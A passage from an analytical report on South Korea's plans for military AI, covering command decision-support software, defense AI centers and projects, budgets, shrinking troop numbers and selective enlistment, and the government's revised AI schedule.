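The columnist Koo Bon-young (2026) argues in *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential* against trusting such systems with so few soldiers behind them. He cites Israel, which relied on a sensor fence along Gaza and moved many of its guards to the West Bank before the 2023 Hamas attack. Koo accepts that AI surveillance should expand, but wants better cameras and secure routes for reinforcements first.

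I find no flaw in the order he proposes.

The Israeli case is relevant to the troop response as well as the sensors, because 6,000 guards could hold the line only if mobile troops arrived in time. The Army's plan to use AI at the fence therefore also needs roads, vehicles and reserves close behind the fence.

### From reports to a recommendation

Command is the roadmap's later and harder stage. A decision-support system for a battlefield commander works in roughly this order:

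1. It merges reports. Drone video, radar tracks and soldiers' messages arrive separately, and the software has to work out which of them describe the same vehicle.
2. It assesses the threat, including what the vehicle is and what it could attack.
3. It ranks the targets by urgency.
4. It recommends which weapon should fire at each one.
5. The commander accepts the recommendation, changes it or rejects it.

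The human decides last, as at Yangpyeong, so the decision depends on every earlier step. If the software counts one tank twice in the first step, the commander sees two tanks and may order fire on an empty field.

The Army has finished the network that such software would run on. In January 2026 DAPA announced that all Army units had the second upgrade of the Army Tactical Command Information System, which links commanders, combat units and supporting units. Samsung SDS and other South Korean companies helped develop it. Defence Blog's *South Korea fields ATCIS C4I upgrade to Army units* reports that it handles more data and connects more kinds of sensors and weapons than before, and shares information in real time. DAPA called it a foundation for AI-based manned-unmanned teaming. The network can carry the data that AI would analyze, but its completion doesn't mean commanders already have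 AI advice they can rely on.

A research project that began in 2025, led by the arms maker LIG Nex1, covers part of that advice. The software company Conan Technology is building models for it that analyze enemy threats to mixed units of soldiers and machines. *Conan Technology Embarks on Demonstrating 'Manned-Unmanned Complex Systems' to Lead Future Battlefields* (Koo Ja-yoon, 2025) reports that Conan also wants to develop the technology for ranking targets and recommending fire. The project has a budget of 5 billion won and aims for a demonstration in combat scenarios by 2028. The roadmap has decision support for commanders entering the force from that year, which leaves no time between demonstrating this technology and fielding it.

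Joint all-domain command and control is further off. The Ministry of National Defense's English pages list it as something to build but give no date. DAPA plans to reuse the Army system's software in a future joint command system for the Army, Navy and Air Force. That system would meet only part of the goal, which also includes space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum.

Kwak Ki-ho, head of the AI institute at the state's Agency for Defense Development, said in July 2026 that the outcome of future wars will depend on how fast a military connects and judges its data so that scattered weapons can fight as one force (Jung, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*). South Korea has a modern Army network but does not yet have the joint network this requires.

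### Who builds the systems

The ministry opened the Defense AI Center on schedule in April 2024. The center started with about 110 civilian and military staff at the Agency for Defense Development in Daejeon, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*. It works on manned-unmanned teaming and on software that shows commanders what is happening on the battlefield, and it adapts civilian AI for military use.

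In 2025 the ministry put its AI work under a single office and opened the top post to candidates from the private sector, according to Asia Economy's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*. It also announced two long-term software projects: an AI assistant to help the minister make policy decisions and another to help commanders in battle. The ministry's English translation calls the assistants "AI policy staff" and "AI combat staff".

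The quickest results should come from AX Sprint, a program that adapts AI products already proven in civilian use. The ministry chose 20 projects and will spend 40 billion won on them by 2027, according to *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (Kim, 2026). Samsung SDS leads work on a military smartphone that can control drones from different manufacturers, which now need separate controllers. Other projects turn drone video into 3D maps, monitor surveillance video, forecast the weather for operations and predict when equipment will wear out. The projects are modest, averaging 2 billion won each, and many concern support work. They are therefore more likely to arrive on time, and errors in tasks such as maintenance forecasting do less harm than targeting errors.

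The ministry is also setting up five regional hubs where the military works with universities and companies. The first opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on October 12, 2026, in partnership with Ajou University. It will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect hazardous chemicals, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). The planned hub in Yongsan, central Seoul, will develop command software with classified military data. The other hubs are Daejeon for AI agents, Busan for maritime logistics and Yangjae for Air Force target recognition.

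### Secret data

All of this software needs military data, much of which is secret. A company can use public images to train a program to recognize people, but it needs recordings from the front to teach it what a crawling soldier looks like through a particular camera in fog. Those recordings could also reveal the cameras' blind spots to an enemy.

The military has reason to be careful about security. In November 2020, the lawmaker Ha Tae-kyung said military investigators had found malicious code that a Chinese company had put in coastal surveillance cameras to steal secrets, according to Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate*. Security worries also kept the military from adopting tactical smartphones, according to Kim.

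Officials discussed how to give companies better access to defense data at a review meeting in August 2025 and again in November, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025). The ministry did not announce new access rules at either meeting. Its later projects seem to work around the problem by bringing companies to the data. AX Sprint lets them test products in real units, and the Yongsan hub should let developers work with classified material under the military's supervision. Until that hub opens, the data shortage will probably hinder the command projects most, since their data is the most sensitive.

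### What the AI may decide

None of the systems described above reaches the "decision" intelligence of the roadmap's third stage. Conan's software would recommend fire, the "combat staff" would assist a commander, and soldiers would go to the spot when an alarm sounded at the fence.

The ministry describes the plan as human-centered. South Korea also hosted the September 2024 REAIM summit on military AI, and under the summit's Blueprint for Action, humans remain responsible. Neither statement specifies how much time and information a commander needs before approving a recommendation. If the commander has ten seconds and sees only the software's first choice, the approval is close to a formality. Technical standards could help with part of this problem. In July 2025, the Defense Technology Quality Institute started a working group to write standards for the safety and reliability of AI weapons,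 according to Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025).

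## Money, manpower and the change of government

The Ministry of National Defense draws up a five-year spending plan every year. It announced its 2023 to 2027 plan on December 28, 2022, while still working on Defense Innovation 4.0. The plan totaled 331.4 trillion won, according to Yang's *Focused Strengthening of the Korean 3-Axis System Over the Next 5 Years*. It allocated 224 trillion won to running the forces and 107.4 trillion to new capability, mostly weapons. By 2027 new capability would make up 36% of the budget, according to Naval News' *South Korea unveils 2023-2027 mid-term defense plan*.

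At the planned average growth of 6.8% a year, that total implies a budget of about 75 trillion won in 2027. The National Assembly approved 72.6 trillion on December 2, 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%* (2026). The 7.3% increase implies about 67.7 trillion for 2026. Lawmakers cut the government's slightly larger request mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper. The approved budget is close to what the military had planned for, so a general lack of money is unlikely to explain the delays in its AI projects.

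### How much goes to AI

The 2022 spending plan put the three-axis system first. It included 20 F-35A stealth fighters, submarines that can launch ballistic missiles, new interceptors and heavier warheads. The items closest to manned-unmanned teaming were much smaller: a display system for individual soldiers, and research on relay drones and swarm control. Yang also reported 11.4 trillion won for weapons research across 107 projects, but gave no separate amount for AI.

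Some spending belongs to both AI and the three-axis system. The plan's support for the three-axis system included a system that merges images from several sources, and the AI roadmap had named the same kind of software as a first-stage goal. Any total for "AI spending" would depend on where the ministry counted such projects.

For 2027, the government proposed to raise drone spending by almost 20%, more than twice the growth rate of the whole budget, as Arthur reported in *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026). It also proposed more money for AI and unmanned surveillance on the ground. Neither increase came with an amount in won, so their size is unclear. Coverage of the final budget also gives no combined figure for AI, drones and teaming.

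Some individual amounts are public:

| Item | Amount (won) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliant defense and wartime command | 11.9 trillion | 2027 |
| KF-21 fighter | 3.3 trillion | 2027, as proposed |
| Main GOP surveillance upgrade | 465 billion | Whole program, still without a contractor |
| AX Sprint | 40 billion | Until 2027 |
| Drone training for all troops | 33 billion | 2026 |
| AI, drones and teaming together | No figure given | |

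The first budget line funds South Korea's effort to take over wartime command of its own and American troops on the peninsula by 2029. This requires better ways to detect and stop North Korean missiles, so the line probably overlaps with the three-axis system. It grew by 32.1%, more than the increase proposed for drone spending.

The KF-21 alone would get a hundred times as much in 2027 as drone training got in 2026, though the difference in priority is smaller than that suggests because drones are cheap. If all 33 billion won went on the 11,265 training drones that Song reported, each would cost about 2.9 million won, or a little over $2,000. The military could buy many drones with a small share of a 72.6 trillion won budget.

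### How many troops there are

The 2022 spending plan would have kept the standing force at 500,000 until 2027, but the force now numbers about 450,000. It fell to that level in 2025, eight years earlier than the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) had expected, according to Yi's *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026).

An eight-year error is odd, because the number of men turning 20 is easy to predict two decades ahead. Some of the error probably comes from career soldiers (officers and noncommissioned officers, or sergeants). The 2022 plan called for about 201,000 of them, rising slightly by 2027. The ministry now puts their share of the standing force at 40%, or only about 180,000. The percentages are rounded, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the military has been losing the career soldiers it needs more of. KIDA's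 forecast that the force would stay above 400,000 until 2038 under the existing system also now looks optimistic.

In August 2026 the ministry used the figure of 500,000 again, this time as its proposed *total* defense workforce for 2040, including civilian employees and standing reservists, who are part-time or full-time reserve soldiers. That total is now 560,000, according to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026). The standing force would shrink by about 100,000. The table applies the ministry's percentages to these totals.

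| | 2026 | 2040 target |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | 270,000 (60%) | 130,000 (37%) |
| Career soldiers | 180,000 (40%) | 220,000 (63%) |
| Standing force | 450,000 | 350,000 |
| Civilians and standing reservists | 110,000 | 150,000 |
| Total workforce | 560,000 | 500,000 |

In 2022, the ministry predicted a standing force of about 350,000 for 2040 and presented that number as the problem Defense Innovation 4.0 would solve. A force of 350,000 is now the target. The larger change is in the makeup of the force, which would have 140,000 fewer conscripts and need about 40,000 more career soldiers.

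### Selective enlistment

President Lee Jae-myung wants to recruit career soldiers from among the men who would otherwise be drafted. Under his selective enlistment proposal, they would still have to serve but, according to Yi, could choose between 10 months as a conscript, down from 18, and 36 months as an NCO with better pay and benefits. New NCOs currently commit to four years.

As of June 2026, the ministry had accepted the choice but was reluctant to shorten conscript service. It planned to recruit 50,000 "technology-intensive" NCOs to operate advanced weapons. Edaily's *'기술집약형 부사관' 신설* (2026) reported that the ministry would create these posts within the existing system of universal conscription. Lee Kang-jin's *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’* (2026) reported that in August the Blue House, the president's office, promised a detailed plan by the end of the year and a start in 2027. The Blue House would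 then adjust the system based on early results.

The president repeated the offer on October 1, Armed Forces Day. He described the NCO option as longer service that helps with later jobs and education, and promised higher basic pay for junior officers and NCOs from 2027, according to NewsTomato's text of the speech. The ministry wants the lowest-ranking NCOs to start on about 40 million won a year by 2029. Paying 50,000 of them at that rate would cost 2 trillion won a year, or 50 times the AX Sprint budget, before subtracting the pay of any soldiers they replace.

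### A calculation for 2035

The length of service matters so much because the number of conscripts in uniform equals the number who join each year multiplied by the years they serve. With the same yearly intake, a 10-month term keeps 56% (10/18) as many conscripts in uniform as an 18-month term.

Song puts the number of men aged 20 in 2035 at 228,000, but not all of them will serve as conscripts. This report uses today's figures to estimate the share who will, and the result is not an official forecast. To keep 270,000 conscripts in uniform for 18 months each, the military needs 180,000 a year, which is 70% of the 257,000 men who were 20 in 2022. The true share could be a little lower, because sailors and airmen serve longer than 18 months, or higher, because the age groups after 2022 are smaller.

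At 70%, the military would draft about 160,000 men in 2035:

- With an 18-month term, it would have about 240,000 conscripts.
- With a 10-month term, it would have about 133,000, or 107,000 fewer.
- If enough of those men chose 36 months instead to fill all 50,000 technical NCO posts, it would have about 119,000 conscripts and 50,000 NCOs. The gap would still be about 70,000.

About 49,000 men a year, or three in ten, would have to choose the longer option to close the gap with volunteers alone. The loss of trained soldiers would be greater than these figures because basic training takes up a larger share of a short term.

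Machines, civilians or reservists would have to fill any posts that the volunteers did not. The clearest official figure for posts that AI could eliminate is the planned cut of 16,000 guards at the general outposts. That would cover less than a quarter of a 70,000-person gap and come about five years too late for 2035.

The same method helps explain the ministry's reluctance. In 2022 the ministry forecast that there would be 135,000 men aged 20 in 2040. If 70% of them served for 18 months, there would be about 142,000 conscripts, slightly more than the ministry's target of 130,000. If they served for 10 months, there would be about 79,000. The ministry's target for 2040 therefore seems to assume a term close to the present one. The president's version would require a further cut to the force or many more career soldiers.

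### What happened to Defense Innovation 4.0

President Yoon declared martial law on December 3, 2024. Lawmakers voted it down within hours, and he lost office the following April. After Lee took over in June 2025, the ministry began a new reform plan instead of updating Yoon's.

A task force held its first meeting in September 2025 and aimed to finish a "Basic Plan for Defense Reform" by June 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*. Its agenda resembled the Yoon government's, covering advanced technology, a shrinking pool of recruits and a military structure for 2040. The ministry's director of defense innovation planning served as the task force's secretary.

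The new plan missed its deadline. On June 9, 2026, the ministry was still holding a seminar on forces, command and budgets. Two days later it published an outline that kept conscription, added selective enlistment and reduced the four conscript ranks to three, according to Oh Dong-ryong's *64년 만의 병 계급 대수술* (2026). In August, then-defense minister Ahn Gyu-back told the president that the new force structure was ready but still needed review by a reform committee. The ministry was still working on the plan on September 3, according to Song's *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까* (2026). The government does not seem to have announced the president's approval by early December.

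Nobody appears to have formally repealed Defense Innovation 4.0, but the ministry has stopped using the name in its main statements. It now refers to "defense reform" and "defense AX" (AI transformation). Its tasks for 2026, which Ahn presented to lawmakers in March, included "implementing defense reform to cultivate an AI-based robust military". The newer agenda has probably absorbed the plan. The AI center, the pilot units and the unmanned vehicles have continued, and the 2023 basic plan seems to be the last one a government has finished.

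Lee's government did make important changes. It set a size for the 2040 force, which Yoon's plan had left open, and made enlistment part of the reform. It also wants to merge some Army corps and combine the three service academies. The troop cuts would come in three stages, the first ending in 2030. A ministry official told NewsTomato that earlier reforms had caused difficulties by cutting troops too quickly. Yoon's ministry had made much the same criticism of his predecessor's reform, and it is more convincing coming from officials under both parties.

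### New dates for military AI

The most detailed AI schedule under Lee comes from outside the defense ministry. In February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT published a national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*. Seven of its 99 tasks concern defense. They build on a December 2025 agreement among four ministries to adapt a South Korean AI model for defense and industry, as Asia Economy reported in *Government Ministries Join Forces to Accelerate AI Transformation* (2025).

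| Deadline | Main defense tasks |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | A chief AI officer and a defense AI committee; a bill for a defense AI law; a separate way of buying AI; rules for sorting military data by secrecy |
| End of 2026 | A security plan for military AI; regular exercises that attack the AI systems to find weaknesses |
| End of 2027 | A foundation model for defense; a secure cloud where companies can develop with military data; a system for testing safety and reliability |
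| End of 2029 | AI systems for noncombat work |
| End of 2030 | AI systems for combat; updates at least every six months; a military-only AI data center |

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that developers adapt to many tasks. The military would start with logistics and administration, where it can quickly adopt civilian products to save manpower. The 2022 roadmap instead started with surveillance, then moved to combat and finally to command.

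The dates have also moved. The action plan calls for AI systems for manned-unmanned cooperation in combat by the end of 2030, three years after the roadmap's date for semi-autonomous vehicles. It does not define how autonomous the systems should be, so the new target is easier to meet and harder to check.

The committee was right to deal with procurement and data, because both held up the earlier projects. It said that buying a weapon takes 10 to 20 years, while AI technology changes every 6 to 12 months, and that even arms makers have limited access to military data. Writing rules for these problems should cost little compared with building weapons, but the ministry has to act on time. An early sign is mixed, as the plan called for a defense AX hub by mid-2026 and the first one opened in Pangyo in October.

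In December 2026 the president's Future Defense Strategy Committee proposed buying attack drones quickly and in large numbers, according to Oh's report on the committee. The committee also wanted the military to obtain a foundation model and a "world model" of the battlefield early. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, so that a commander or another AI system can try out actions in simulation. The foundation model was already in the February action plan.

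### Can machines replace soldiers?

President Lee said in August 2026 that keeping an infantry-heavy military was "neither feasible nor desirable", according to Asia Economy's *President Lee* (2026). It is hard to dispute that this is not feasible, since the men who will turn 20 in 2040 have already been born. Yi concluded that no change in service length or incentives can alter their number. That is true, but the length of service still has a large effect on how many of them are in uniform at once.

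For the outcome to be "desirable", machines would also have to take over jobs such as guarding, scouting and carrying supplies, and a smaller number of experienced soldiers would have to be able to run them. The resulting force would have to be strong enough to deter North Korea.

One objection is that drones need people too. Song uses the American MQ-9 Reaper as an example. It has no pilot on board, but one person flies it, another operates its sensors and weapons, and others maintain the aircraft, ground station and satellite links. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps created a unit just to maintain its large drones. Cheap drones need less upkeep, since a squad can throw away a $2,000 drone when it breaks. But even they reduce the number of soldiers needed only if one person can run several at once, as the Army hopes.

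The military also has trouble finding experienced soldiers. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network, a private defense group, told Yi that few people already apply for short-term NCO posts because many would rather start a civilian career sooner. A 10-month conscript term would make that choice more attractive. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute doubted that the military could maintain its numbers even if it relied more on recruitment.

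The national committee was just as worried about the shortage of junior officers, which it called a collapse of the military's future backbone. It wrote that AI weapons are no more than scrap metal without specialists to use them, and recommended letting officers and NCOs earn a master's degree in AI during their service, starting in 2027. Higher pay and a useful degree are sensible responses, but civilian employers want the same people. According to Song, South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024.

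The size of North Korea's standing force, which the ministry's 2022 White Paper put at about 1.28 million, is another reason for caution. If it stays that size, the South would be outnumbered by more than three and a half to one in 2040, up from nearly three to one today. South Korea has long relied on better weapons and the American alliance to make up for its smaller force, and drones could strengthen its defense of a border it knows well. Drones would help less if its troops had to take and hold ground in the North, search buildings or control a population; at Yangpyeong, too, soldiers on foot had to take the last position.

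Reservists could do some of this work. The ministry plans to raise the number of "full-time reserve" posts from 3,700 to 7,000 in 2027, The Korea Herald reported. The extra 3,300 posts are few compared with a possible gap of 70,000. The rest of the argument would be much easier to judge if the ministry published how many operators, mechanics and drivers a new mixed unit needs, compared with an ordinary unit doing the same job.
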